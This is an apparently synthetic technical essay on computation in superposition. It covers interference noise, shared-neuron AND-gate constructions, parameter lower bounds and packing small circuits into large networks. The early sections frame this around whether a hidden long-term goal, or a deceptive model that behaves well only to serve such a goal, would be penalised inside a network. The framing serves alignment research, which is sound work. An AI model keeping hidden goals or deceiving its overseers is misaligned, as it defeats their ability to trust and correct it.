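# The interference cost of running extra circuits in superposition

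## Shared neurons, interference and the three costs of extra cognition

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input or an intermediate result, such as "this text is in French". Features in superposition share neurons, so each one that is present slightly disturbs the reading of the others. This disturbance is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks, and theorists have since extended the idea from the features a network holds to the circuits that compute with them. A language model might have some extra cognition that runs all the time alongside its machinery for predicting text, such as a long-term goal that bears on every word it writes. The cost of this extra cognition depends on what is scarce inside the network, and freedom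 from interference may be one such resource.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In most theoretical work on superposition, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed afterwards. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A layer of D neurons produces D numbers, called its activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in D-dimensional space.

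Large language models use a layered design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector, the residual stream, for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer writes by adding its result to the stream, where it stays until a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a single block of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times more neurons have written to the stream than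 it has dimensions.

A circuit is a set of weights that computes one function from some features to others, possibly over several layers. A very small one might take the feature "the last word was Barack" and raise the probability of "Obama".

### How much noise an active feature adds

If every feature had its own neuron, reading one would never pick up interference from another. Networks more often represent a feature as a direction in activation space, and when several features are present, their vectors add. A later neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and summing the results. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A space of D dimensions fits at most D mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

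Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, split such a readout into signal and cross-talk. Write w for the directions, all of length 1, and f for the strengths of the features. Then

readout of feature i = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. Only features that are active, meaning present on this input, contribute to it.

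Suppose now that the directions are random. The squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 sum to 1, and a random arrow favours no axis, so its squared overlap with any given direction averages 1/D. The overlap itself is as often positive as negative and averages zero. With k other features active at strength 1, the sum has k independent terms, their variances add to k/D, and the typical size of the noise is the square root:

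noise ≈ √(k/D).

The table shows this calculation for D = 1,000. The last column is for a network with a million absent features that counts a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Other active features, k | Typical noise, √(k/D) | Expected false alarms among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.105 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.20 | about 6,200 |

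Going from ten active features to eleven raises the noise by only 0.005, and doubling the noise takes four times as many active features. False alarms grow much faster because they come from the thin tail of the noise distribution, and adding the eleventh feature triples them. The number of stored features does not appear in the formula. It matters only because each additional stored feature adds a readout that can go wrong by chance.

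Arranging feature directions better than at random reduces interference only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap of any set of directions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is an average squared overlap of 0.0009 per pair, compared with 0.001 for random directions. The best possible arrangement would reduce the noise from ten active features from 0.10 to about 0.095. This assumes that all pairs of features are equally likely to occur together and that each feature is read out along its own direction. A network can do better by letting features overlap heavily if they hardly ever appear on the same input.

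A ReLU can also filter out interference between features. The smallest example in the survey stores two features in a single dimension by giving them opposite signs, so that the activation is f₁ − f₂. One ReLU reads the positive side and another reads the negative side. Both readings are exact unless the two features occur together, when they cancel and both ReLUs output zero. If each feature is present, independently, on a tenth of inputs, the expected squared error is 0.02. Giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other gives an error of 0.1. The advantage of sharing vanishes once each feature is present half the time. Sharing therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored features are active on any one input.

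Elhage and colleagues saw training make the same tradeoff in toy models, where small networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when features were usually present, but more than two when features were sparse. A slightly negative bias helped by pushing small positive noise below zero, where the ReLU removes it, though it also shrank the true signal a little.

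### Why computing is harder than storing

Everything so far concerns storing features and recovering them downstream. A network that computes also has to make new features from the stored ones, in a form that its later layers can use.

The logical AND of two features is a simple, useful computation whose result should be 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can do it by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the readouts of the two features. If each readout is wrong by up to ε, the neuron's output can fall as low as 1 − 2ε when both features are present and rise as high as 2ε when only one is. At ε = 0.1 these limits are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two cases stay well apart. At ε = 0.25 both limits are 0.5, and the output no longer reliably distinguishes them. With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, about one readout in eighty is off by more than 0.25. With forty active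 features, about one in five is.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this difference with two definitions. A feature is weakly represented if a hyperplane in activation space separates the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it, however small the gap between them. The stricter definition requires a readout within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. When ε is small, a layer of neurons can compute the AND or OR of features that meet the stricter definition, and the result can again be read out accurately. This is not guaranteed for weakly represented features. The paper proves that two features can each be separable even though no layer of neurons can make their AND separable. A probe could therefore find both features in a network whose next layer could not make their AND separable.

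Depth makes the demand harder to meet. The inputs to the first layer may already be laid out conveniently. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) stresses that from the second layer on, each intermediate result must come out in a form that later layers can use, and the noise must stay smaller than the signal throughout. A network can therefore store far more features than it can compute. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, whereas *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features for broad classes of logical tasks.

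Computation in superposition means computing more functions than there are neurons, with the functions sharing neurons. This is the kind of superposition that matters for extra cognition, because a goal has to take part in computation to influence what a model does. A stored representation that no later layer can use would have no effect on the model's behavior.

### Time, depth, parameters and noise

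The idea that extra cognition might carry a penalty is older than the work on superposition, and it first concerned computation time. In learning theory, a prior is a preference among possible solutions that applies before any data come in. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) describes a speed prior as a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that no efficient computation produces. More loosely, it is a preference for computations that take less time or fewer steps. The essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats it as a family of preferences, some of which count the steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, while others count the size or depth of a circuit of logic gates.

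AI safety researchers took an interest in extra cognition because of an argument about deception. A model that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal has to do the task and also work out that behaving well serves that goal. An honest model skips the second step, so a preference for speed might favour it.

A speed prior over running time does not directly affect which computations a neural network of fixed design performs within a forward pass. An ordinary forward pass carries out the same multiplications in the same order whatever the activations are, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number, so spending part of the pass on a long-term goal does not make it slower. A commenter on the essay makes the related point that networks of equal depth all run at about the same speed. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*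 (2024) also disagree about whether reasoning about Turing machines applies to neural networks at all. A penalty on length would, however, affect reasoning that a model writes out as text, because each additional token takes another forward pass.

Within a single pass, extra cognition can still use up three things.

Serial depth is the resource most similar to time. A fifty-layer transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, and a calculation that needs an earlier result has to wait for a later layer. Extra cognition uses no additional depth if it runs in parallel with the main task, but it does if the answer has to wait for its conclusion, as it would if the model reasoned first about its goal and only then about the task. A model can avoid most of this delay by caching the conclusion, so that it only requires a lookup. This is the essay's objection to the deception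 argument. If the cache is in the weights, it uses parameters instead of depth.

Parameters are scarce because every operation takes some minimum amount of information to specify. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) conclude from this in *Circuits in Superposition* that a large network cannot contain more distinct operations than it has parameters, however the operations share neurons. Weights that specify a goal are not available for grammar or arithmetic. The goal takes up the same number of weights whether the network uses it on every token or on one in a million.

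Interference, the remaining cost, does depend on use. In the calculation above, a feature adds noise only when it is present. The same distinction applies to circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel build large networks out of many small ones and count how many of the small ones receive a non-zero input on a given pass. A stored circuit is active if it receives such an input and does work on the current token, and idle otherwise.

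A circuit has a storage cost, which comes from having it in the network's weights even while it is idle, and a running cost, which arises on the tokens where it is active. The storage cost can involve noise as well as parameters. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that a circuit's activations disappear when it is off but its weights remain, so an idle circuit can still pass on noise that active circuits have caused.

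An always-on circuit causes interference on every token. A circuit that is active on one token in a thousand causes, on average, a thousandth as much. This running cost also depends on how many features the circuit keeps active at once. In a space of 1,000 dimensions with ten features already active, a goal that adds one feature raises the typical noise from 0.10 to 0.105, while a goal that adds thirty raises it to 0.20.

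The question is whether this interference, more than the parameters a circuit occupies, is the main burden of keeping something like a long-term goal active on every token. If it is, a network could store many idle goals with little burden, and only the goals it kept running would interfere heavily with its other computations. If parameters matter more, a goal that shapes every word burdens the network no more than an equally large one that it almost never uses.

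## Computing many logical ANDs with fewer neurons

An AND gate is about the simplest circuit that combines two features. With one neuron per gate, computing the AND of every pair among m features takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or about 50 million for 10,000 features. Hänni and colleagues showed that gates can share neurons if only a few features are active at once. Their design is simple enough that we can calculate by hand how much interference each additional stored gate or active feature adds.

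### Random wiring

Each feature in the design is either 0 or 1, and each neuron connects to a random selection of features. Every possible wire exists with the same small probability p and has weight 1. The bias is −1, so a neuron's output is

ReLU(number of active features connected to it − 1).

A neuron's output is zero unless at least two of its features are active. One neuron's output is not enough to identify which two, but each pair of features shares many neurons, all of which respond when both features are active. The average output of these shared neurons serves as the readout for the AND of that pair.

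In a layer with D = 1,000,000 neurons, 10,000 input features and connection probability p = 0.01, each neuron connects to about 100 features. Both features in a given pair connect to a given neuron with probability p² = 0.0001, so each pair shares about 100 neurons. Each neuron takes part in the readouts of almost 5,000 pairs. The layer has 100 times as many neurons as input features, but it computes about 50 times as many ANDs as it has neurons.

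### The error in the readout

Suppose that k features are active, and consider the readout for one pair.

If both members are active, each shared neuron receives 2 from the pair, and the bias subtracts 1. The neuron therefore outputs 1, plus 1 for every other active feature connected to it. There are k − 2 other active features, so its average output is 1 + (k − 2)p.

If only one member is active, its contribution cancels the bias exactly. The neuron then outputs the number of other active features connected to it. Since there are k − 1 other active features, a readout that should be 0 averages (k − 1)p.

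If neither member of the pair is active, a shared neuron responds only when two or more of the k active features connect to it by chance. The average response is then about k(k − 1)p²/2, which is much smaller.

| Active features, k | Both members active (should be 1) | One member active (should be 0) | Neither active (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
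| 10 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The table uses p = 0.01. When one member is active, each further active feature adds p to the false output. All the weights are positive, so these contributions never cancel, and the error grows in proportion to k. The noise in merely representing features grew with the square root of k, because overlaps between random directions are negative as often as positive.

A smaller p reduces the error but requires more neurons. Each pair shares about Dp² neurons, so if p is halved, the layer must be four times as wide to keep that number the same. When the number of other active features doubles, keeping the average error constant requires halving p and therefore quadrupling the width.

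The average over shared neurons must also give the right answer for pairs whose shared neurons happen to connect to several of the active features. With 100 shared neurons and five active features, the false output typically varies by about 0.02 around its average of 0.04. If a readout above 0.5 counts as a 1, summing a standard bound on rare events (the Chernoff bound) over all pairs and all inputs with up to five active features shows that a random wiring has less than a 2 percent chance of ever making a mistake.

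By the same calculation, doubling the number of features to 20,000 quadruples the number of ANDs but requires only about 7 percent more neurons for the same assurance. Allowing six active features instead of five requires about 25 percent more. The number of neurons in this design therefore depends mostly on how many features can be active at once, and very little on how many ANDs are stored. The number of weights does grow with the number of ANDs, because each new feature adds about 10,000 wires and makes 10,000 new ANDs available. That is one wire per AND, before counting the weights that read the results.

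The published theorem requires many more neurons than this example. For a fixed number of active features and a readout error of at most ε, the required width is proportional to log⁸m/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m, in base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. For 10,000 features it is still about a billion. Much of this comes from wide safety margins in the proof, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons. For 10,000 features that is about 31,000, when 100 would be enough. The theorem describes how width grows for very large m and can't be used to estimate the width of a realistically sized network.

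Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random, normally distributed weights also makes every pairwise AND readable, so the wiring doesn't have to be sparse or carefully chosen. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If one of the features is absent, the sign of its weight doesn't affect the neuron's output, and the sum averages zero. If both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and the sum is positive. The error is again roughly proportional to k, at about k/√D. An AND that a probe finds in a network's activations may therefore be a by-product of random weights that no later layer uses.

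### Inputs in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input. Inside a network, the inputs to a layer are usually in superposition too, so a neuron has to read its features from overlapping directions. Its weight vector is the sum of the directions of the features connected to it. Each feature's readout has a small error, even when the feature is absent.

This is how stored features that are idle come to matter. An absent feature causes no interference itself, but its connection lets in whatever noise the active features leave along its direction. A neuron connected to pm features adds up pm such errors. If their signs are random, the total is about √(pm) times the size of one error, which was √(k/D) in the earlier calculation. With p close to 1/√D, the noise reaching each neuron is

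√(mk/D^1.5).

The interference stays small only while m, the number of stored features, is well below D^1.5/k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten thousand neurons could then handle up to about 1,000,000/k features. The number of stored features didn't affect the noise in a single readout, but it limits the layer because each neuron combines so many readouts.

### Error correction between layers

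A deep circuit uses the outputs of one layer of gates as inputs to the next, so without correction, small errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs, which re-encodes the same features with less noise.

The correction layer gives every feature a new random code of about √(D/k) neurons, each with a plus or minus sign. It reads each feature from the noisy activations and adds that feature's code to the neurons. Without noise, every neuron would now hold a whole number, usually 0, or +1 or −1 if it belongs to the code of one active feature. The layer then rounds each value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

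ReLUs can do the rounding. The function

3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

is 0 for all x up to 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Several copies side by side make a staircase. As long as the noise on a neuron is below 1/3, the staircase removes it entirely.

Some error remains because codes overlap. If three or more active features use the same neuron, their sum can fall outside the range from −2 to 2, and the rounding cuts it off. Such collisions are rare while k is below about the cube root of D, which is 21 for 10,000 neurons. If the error before correction is within the tolerable range, the readout error afterward is about √(k/D) regardless of how large it was before, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

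Computing many ANDs with fewer neurons requires a nonlinearity. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that when features greatly outnumber the D dimensions, every linear readout has a worst-case error of at least about 1/√D. Applying a threshold to the same readout can still identify exactly which features are active.

Combining AND layers with correction layers gives the main result for deep networks. Take a circuit of logic gates with n gates in each layer, in which at most k values are active at any layer. A network of width about

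n^(2/3) × k²

can carry it out, using two layers for every layer of the circuit. The result ignores logarithmic factors and allows mistakes on a negligible fraction of inputs.

The required width D grows with the square of k, the number of active values. For a fixed D, the largest circuit that fits has n = D^1.5/k³ gates, so going from five active values to six reduces n by 42 percent. Sharing neurons only beats giving each gate its own neuron if n is larger than D, which requires D to exceed k⁶. This threshold is about 16,000 neurons for five active values and a million for ten.

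The required width may well be lower. The AND layer leaves an error of about k/√D, and each neuron in the correction layer combines the readouts of about n/√(kD) features. Keeping the combined noise small requires a width of about n^(2/3) × k, with a single power of k. The break-even width would then be k³, or only 1,000 neurons for ten active values. Hänni and colleagues do not prove a lower bound that would show which power of k is correct.

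Their proof is also unfinished. The main text gives a sketch, and the appendix that should complete it contains draft passages, some of which break off mid-argument. For computing all pairwise ANDs from inputs in superposition, the abstract gives a width of m^(2/3), while the theorem in the text gives √m. The exponents are plausible, since simple noise estimates reproduce the two-thirds power, but they are less well established than the single-layer result. All of these results concern features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues leave open whether a significant share of the features in real networks is sparse.

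### Counting the parameters

Adler and Shavit instead ask how small a network could possibly be. They consider a network of fixed design that must be able to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs, with the results in any chosen order, by changing only its parameters. Their proof of a lower bound counts the functions that the parameters have to distinguish, so it needs no theory of interference.

The ANDs of M different pairs of features can appear at the output in M! orders. When only the two features in one pair are active, exactly one AND is true, and its position at the output is that pair's place in the order. Running one such input for each of the M pairs therefore reveals the whole order.

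Two different orders therefore need different parameters, because a network with the same parameters would produce the same outputs for both, and those outputs would be wrong for one of them. The parameters must have at least M! possible settings, so storing them takes at least log₂(M!) bits. For large M this is close to M log₂M − 1.44M. A million gates need about 18.5 million bits, and one more gate adds about 20.

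The bound changes little if the network may give wrong answers on a fraction ε of the test inputs, with ε below one half. Adler and Shavit select a collection of orders in which any two disagree on more than 2ε of the tests, so the network's answers are still closer to those of the correct order than to those of any other in the collection. Error-correcting codes recover garbled messages in the same way. The collection can contain at least ((1 − 2ε)M)! orders. With errors on a tenth of the tests, a million gates still need about 14.5 million bits.

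If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, there is a minimum number of neurons. A layer with D inputs and D outputs has D² weights, so D must be at least about √(M log M). Equivalently, the ceiling for D neurons is about D²/log D features. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons with 8-bit weights hold 16 million bits, ignoring the biases, which is enough to specify at most about 875,000 gates in a chosen order.

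Merely representing M features takes a number of neurons proportional to log M, if only a fixed small number of features are active at a time. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, log M is about 20, while √(M log M) is about 4,500. The gap widens quickly because each additional neuron multiplies the number of features a layer can represent but adds only about 2D weights to a D × D layer.

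The bits are needed to specify which inputs lead to which outputs, not to compute the AND itself. Adler and Shavit prove the same kind of bound for a network that only has to put its input features into a prescribed order, which involves no logic.

Every test input in the argument for ANDs has two active features, and allowing more would not weaken the bound. The bound is therefore on the number of bits needed to store the gates, and each gate needs its share of those bits even if its inputs never occur.

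If the network may output the ANDs in any order, the error-free bound falls to M log₂(P/M) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. Choosing a million gates from 50 million pairs then takes at least 5.6 million bits. With errors allowed, Adler and Shavit can prove only a lower bound proportional to M, and only if M is at most half of all pairs. The bounds apply to a whole family of tasks, and Shi and colleagues stress that a network specialised for one function could be much smaller.

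### Routing inputs to outputs

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes M chosen ANDs with about √M log M neurons in a constant number of layers, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. That neuron count is larger than their lower bound by a factor of only √(log M).

The main idea is to organise the neurons around the outputs. In the random wiring, a neuron connects to random features and a readout can pick out any pair afterwards. Here each wanted AND gets its own small random set of neurons, called an output channel, and both of its inputs go to that channel. The computation has four steps:

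1. Recover an approximate value for each input feature by averaging over the neurons that encode it.
2. Add each feature's value to the channels of all the ANDs that use it.
3. Subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, which leaves a channel active only if both of its inputs are present.
4. Average over each channel and encode the results in a new set of random codes, ready for the next layer.

The intermediate lists with one entry per feature would take far too many neurons, but the running network never computes them, because the neighbouring steps are matrix multiplications that can be combined in advance into a single D × D matrix. Thresholds then round values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, so no error passes to the next layer and the construction can be repeated to any depth.

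Output channels work well for features that take part in few gates. With M gates and D neurons, a feature used in t gates occupies about t log M neurons, and two such features that are both active overlap by chance on about (t log M)²/D neurons. When t reaches the fourth root of M (about 32 for a million gates), this overlap is about log M neurons, which is as large as a channel.

Features used in more gates than this need separate treatment. There cannot be many of them, since each accounts for many gates, so the network can give each its own random code, much as in the design by Hänni and colleagues. Gates that combine a heavily used feature with a lightly used one need a mixture of both methods. If two features that are each used in more than √M gates were active together, they would produce many false outputs in this part of the network. Adler and Shavit add a neuron that detects this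 and switches the affected outputs off. Another part of the network computes the AND of those two features.

Adler and Shavit state that this kind of routing was later found in small trained networks, which suggests that it is not only a proof technique.

### The cost of more active inputs

This construction assumes at most two active inputs, and its switch-off neuron depends on that assumption. If two very heavily used features and one lightly used feature are active, the neuron turns off the ANDs between the lightly used feature and the heavily used ones, although those ANDs should be true.

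To handle more active inputs, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network side by side. They group the copies into pairs and assign every input at random to one copy in each pair. A copy gives the correct answer for two active inputs if it contains both of them and no other active input. With k active inputs, a given pair of copies includes such a copy with probability 1/2^(k−1), because the two inputs must land in the same copy, which has probability 1/2, and each of the other k − 2 must land in the opposite copy. Another detector switches off copies that contain too many active inputs, and the network combines the rest.

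Making this work for every possible set of active inputs takes about

k × 2^k × log m

copies. (Adler and Shavit write v for k.) Leaving out the logarithm, the factor is 24 for three active inputs, 160 for five and 384 for six. Each additional active input more than doubles the size of the network. If all constants are set to one, a million gates take about 20,000 neurons with two active inputs. With three, the general construction already takes several million, more than one neuron per gate.

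The factor is an upper bound on the network size needed to compute the ANDs, so a smaller network might also work. Adler and Shavit say that most parts of their construction work for any constant number of active inputs, so the copies mainly fix the part that doesn't. The k² of Hänni and colleagues also grows much more slowly. If their sketch is right, exponential growth is avoidable, at least at a width of n^(2/3).

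For Boolean gates, there is a proven minimum network size for storage, but no proven minimum that rises with activity. The designs theorists have built do need larger networks as activity rises, by factors that range from k² to k × 2^k, though an unknown design could need less.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers appear at first to contradict each other. Computing the AND of every pair of m features takes about M = m²/2 outputs, and Adler and Shavit's lower bound for that many outputs is more than m neurons. Hänni and colleagues compute all of these ANDs with about √m neurons when the inputs are in superposition, and with a power of log m neurons when each input has its own line.

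The difference arises because computing the ANDs of all pairs is one fixed task for a given m, so no parameters are needed to specify which pairs are wanted. The formula for outputs in any order gives the same answer, because log₂(P/M) is zero when M equals P, the number of possible pairs. Adler and Shavit's bound applies when one design has to produce any chosen list in any chosen order.

The random wiring leaves the choice to the readout. Someone who knows the weights can find the neurons shared by a given pair and average them, but the layer's width doesn't account for the information needed to do this. Once a later layer has to use particular ANDs for particular purposes, those readouts become part of its weights and the counting argument applies. In the example with a million neurons, the later layer must read about 100 neurons for each AND it uses.

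A difference in accuracy cannot explain the gap because, as Shi and colleagues note, applying a threshold at one half makes any readout with an error below one half exact.

The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues must deliver particular results to particular gates. Their width of n^(2/3) is consistent with the limit, since it is larger than √(n log n) for large n. The table compares the formulas for a million features or gates, with all constants and unstated logarithmic factors set to one.

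| Task | Width | For a million | Effect of more active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent M features | log M | 20 | Formula assumes a fixed number |
| Compute M chosen ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | √(M log M) | 4,500 | None; holds with two active |
| Compute M chosen ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √M log M | 20,000 with two active | Factor of k × 2^k × log m |
| Run a circuit with M gates per layer (Hänni and colleagues) | M^(2/3) × k² | 40,000 with two active | Factor of k² |

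The routing construction needs fewer neurons than the deep-circuit construction when M is very large, but at a million gates it could need more, depending on the constants that the table leaves out.

### If any number of features may be active

All of these savings depend on sparsity. In the random wiring with p = 0.01, the average false output reaches the threshold of 0.5 once 51 features are active. A better design might tolerate more active features, which raises the question of whether any design could work without sparsity.

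Adler and Shavit mention a reason to doubt it, which they credit to the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. If a single layer could compute M chosen ANDs correctly on every input, however many features were active, with substantially fewer than M/log M neurons, this would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The conjecture is about two collections, each with n lists of zeros and ones. The task is to decide whether some list in the first and some list in the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every list in the first with every list in the second takes about n² steps. According to *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026), the conjecture is that, for any fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can do the task in n^(2−ε) steps once the length of the lists is a large enough multiple of log n.

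The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis supports this conjecture by implying it. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm for the general logical satisfiability problem is much faster than trying every assignment. Williams's *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* states the contrapositive, that refuting the conjecture for lists of length proportional to log n would refute the hypothesis.

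The hypothesis implies the conjecture but not vice versa, so refuting the hypothesis removes this support without refuting the conjecture. Adler and Shavit's parameter bound depends on neither, since it comes from counting alone and requires no assumptions about how hard any problem is to solve.

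## Packing many small networks into one large network

An AND gate takes one step and outputs 0 or 1. A circuit that pursued a goal would probably need several layers and would work with graded values, such as how strongly the goal bears on the current sentence. Bushnaq and Mendel extended neuron sharing to such circuits by treating each one as a small neural network and packing many of them into a large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq later found that errors grew too fast in this design and replaced it.

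The large network has D neurons per layer and stores T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer and the same number of layers as the large network. On any forward pass, z of the circuits are active. The large network has to approximately reproduce the outputs of whichever circuits are active.

With D = 10,000, d = 10, T = 5,000 and z = 5, the circuits together have 50,000 neurons per layer, five times as many as the large network. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 circuits would fit. Weights are much less scarce. Each circuit has 10 × 10 = 100 weights per layer, so all the circuits together have 500,000, while a layer of the large network has 100 million.

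### The mistake in the first design

Bushnaq and Mendel used a network with a residual stream. They stored each circuit's values along random directions in the stream and made several copies of each circuit's neurons in the large network. They required the circuits to tolerate some noise, meaning that small random errors at a neuron's input should change later activations only slightly. They estimated the noise in one layer and argued that it would stay small in every later layer.

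The estimate is correct for one layer, but the argument for later layers fails. After each block of neurons, the output weights read out every stored circuit and write the result back to the residual stream. The result for an idle circuit should be zero, but it shares neurons with active circuits, so its readout contains a little noise. Thousands of idle circuits add such noise to the stream at once, and no nonlinearity removes it before the next layer reads the stream.

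Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that, without any suppression, the typical error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, or 2.2 in the example. At that rate, an error that is 7 percent of the signal in the first layer would be larger than the signal by the fifth layer.

The corrected design has no residual stream, although Linsefors and Bushnaq say that a different embedding would allow one. A ReLU now acts directly on the neurons where the circuits write their results, and each circuit uses only a small set of neurons. The noise requirement is also stricter, because an idle circuit must now output exactly zero when its input is only small noise. The design still supports the first version's main conclusion that the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons.

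### Where the copies go

Each neuron of a small circuit has S copies in the large network, and its value is read out by averaging them. Linsefors and Bushnaq divide each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The copies of every circuit's first neuron go into the first block, those of the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron, which matters because they are often active together.

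Within a block, two circuits may share at most one neuron. The method ensures this by spacing the copies of each circuit evenly and varying the spacing from circuit to circuit. With three copies, for example, one circuit could use neurons 0, 5 and 10 and another could use neurons 0, 7 and 14. They share neuron 0. The distance from there to a second shared neuron would have to be a multiple of both 5 and 7, so at least 35, but neither circuit spans more than 14. Circuits with the same spacing use separate neurons, and the method moves to a new spacing when no more circuits fit at the current one.

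No two circuits may occupy the same pair of neurons, which limits the number of copies. A block of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, and a circuit with S copies of each neuron occupies S(S − 1)/2 of them, so 5,000 circuits could have at most 14 copies per neuron. The spacing method does not reach this limit, but it can fit 5,000 circuits with six copies per neuron. Each neuron in the large network is then part of about 30 circuits.

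The weights between two layers of the large network are a sum with one term per stored circuit. Each term performs three operations:

1. Read the circuit's values in the previous layer by averaging over the copies.
2. Multiply them by the circuit's own d × d weight matrix.
3. Write each result to all S copies of the corresponding neuron in the next layer.

The ReLU then acts on the total that each large neuron receives from all the circuits.

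The allocation also changes from layer to layer. A random reshuffle gives each circuit a different set of neurons in the next layer, so it shares neurons with different circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq didn't notice that this was necessary until they implemented the design in code.

The first layer is an exception because the designer can choose how the inputs enter the network. The inputs can arrive with the first multiplication already done, so that multiplication adds no error. Every later layer must take the previous layer's output as it is.

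### What the circuits must satisfy

Linsefors and Bushnaq make four assumptions:

- Few circuits are active at once. In the example, z = 5 is far below D/d = 1,000.
- Every neuron of an idle circuit has an activation of zero.
- Small noise in an idle circuit's activations does not change this in the next layer.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The design depends most on the third assumption, and many useful functions violate it. For instance, a circuit that copies a number passes on any small error in its input without shrinking it. To meet the assumption, each neuron needs a threshold that small noise cannot cross.

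A circuit without such a threshold can get one from two extra neurons that act as a switch. The switch is off when the circuit's input is close to zero, and the rest of the circuit produces an output only when the switch is on. A commenter on *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), a follow-up that tests the design, points out that language models may contain something similar. Ferrando and colleagues found features that indicate whether a model recognises a named entity and control whether it looks up facts about that entity. In the packing model, the two extra neurons raise d from 10 to 12. Because capacity is inversely proportional to the square of d, about 31 percent fewer circuits fit.

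*Rotations in Superposition* also drops the assumption of uncorrelated weights from the list and adds one that the original design already needed, that an active circuit must not amplify its own errors. If a circuit doubled every error in each layer, an error of 1 percent would exceed the signal after seven layers, even if the circuit shared no neurons with others.

Some evidence suggests that real models suppress small noise. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that small changes to the activations of six language models had little effect on later layers. A change along a single candidate feature direction had more effect than a change of the same size split between two such directions. A network that removes interference while preserving features should behave this way, but the result does not show that entire idle circuits stay at zero.

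### From active circuits into idle ones

The first kind of error arises because active circuits put values on neurons that idle circuits also read. Call this spillover.

Two circuits in the example share a neuron in a given block with probability 6 × 6/1,000, or 3.6 percent. Suppose an idle circuit shares one of its six copies with an active circuit whose activation there is v. The other five copies are at zero, so the average is v/6 instead of 0.

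In general, the overlap has probability S²d/D and the error is 1/S of the active circuit's activation. Squaring the error and multiplying by the probability gives d/D, and S cancels. More copies make overlaps more frequent but each one less harmful, and the average squared error stays the same. If the contributions from the z active circuits are uncorrelated, their variances add:

spillover variance ≈ zd/D.

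This is measured as a fraction of the squared size of an active circuit's activations. In the example it is 0.005, so the typical error is 7 percent of the size of the activations.

The number of copies does affect the largest errors. An idle circuit that shares neurons with all five active circuits could have a readout as high as 5/6 of a normal activation. On a typical input, about 780 of the 5,000 circuits overlap with exactly one active circuit, nearly 60 with two or more, and about two with three or more. Circuits in the last group could have readouts of at least half the normal strength. The thresholds have to be high enough to block these rare, larger errors as well as the typical error of 7 percent.

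Active circuits interfere with each other in the same way. Each receives interference from the z − 1 other active circuits, so the variance is (z − 1)d/D, or 0.004. In the first layer, this is the only error in an active circuit.

### Back through the weights of idle circuits

A larger error arises from the second layer on, because the weights of idle circuits stay in place. If an idle circuit's readout contains spillover, the circuit's weights transform that spillover and write the result to the circuit's copies in the next layer.

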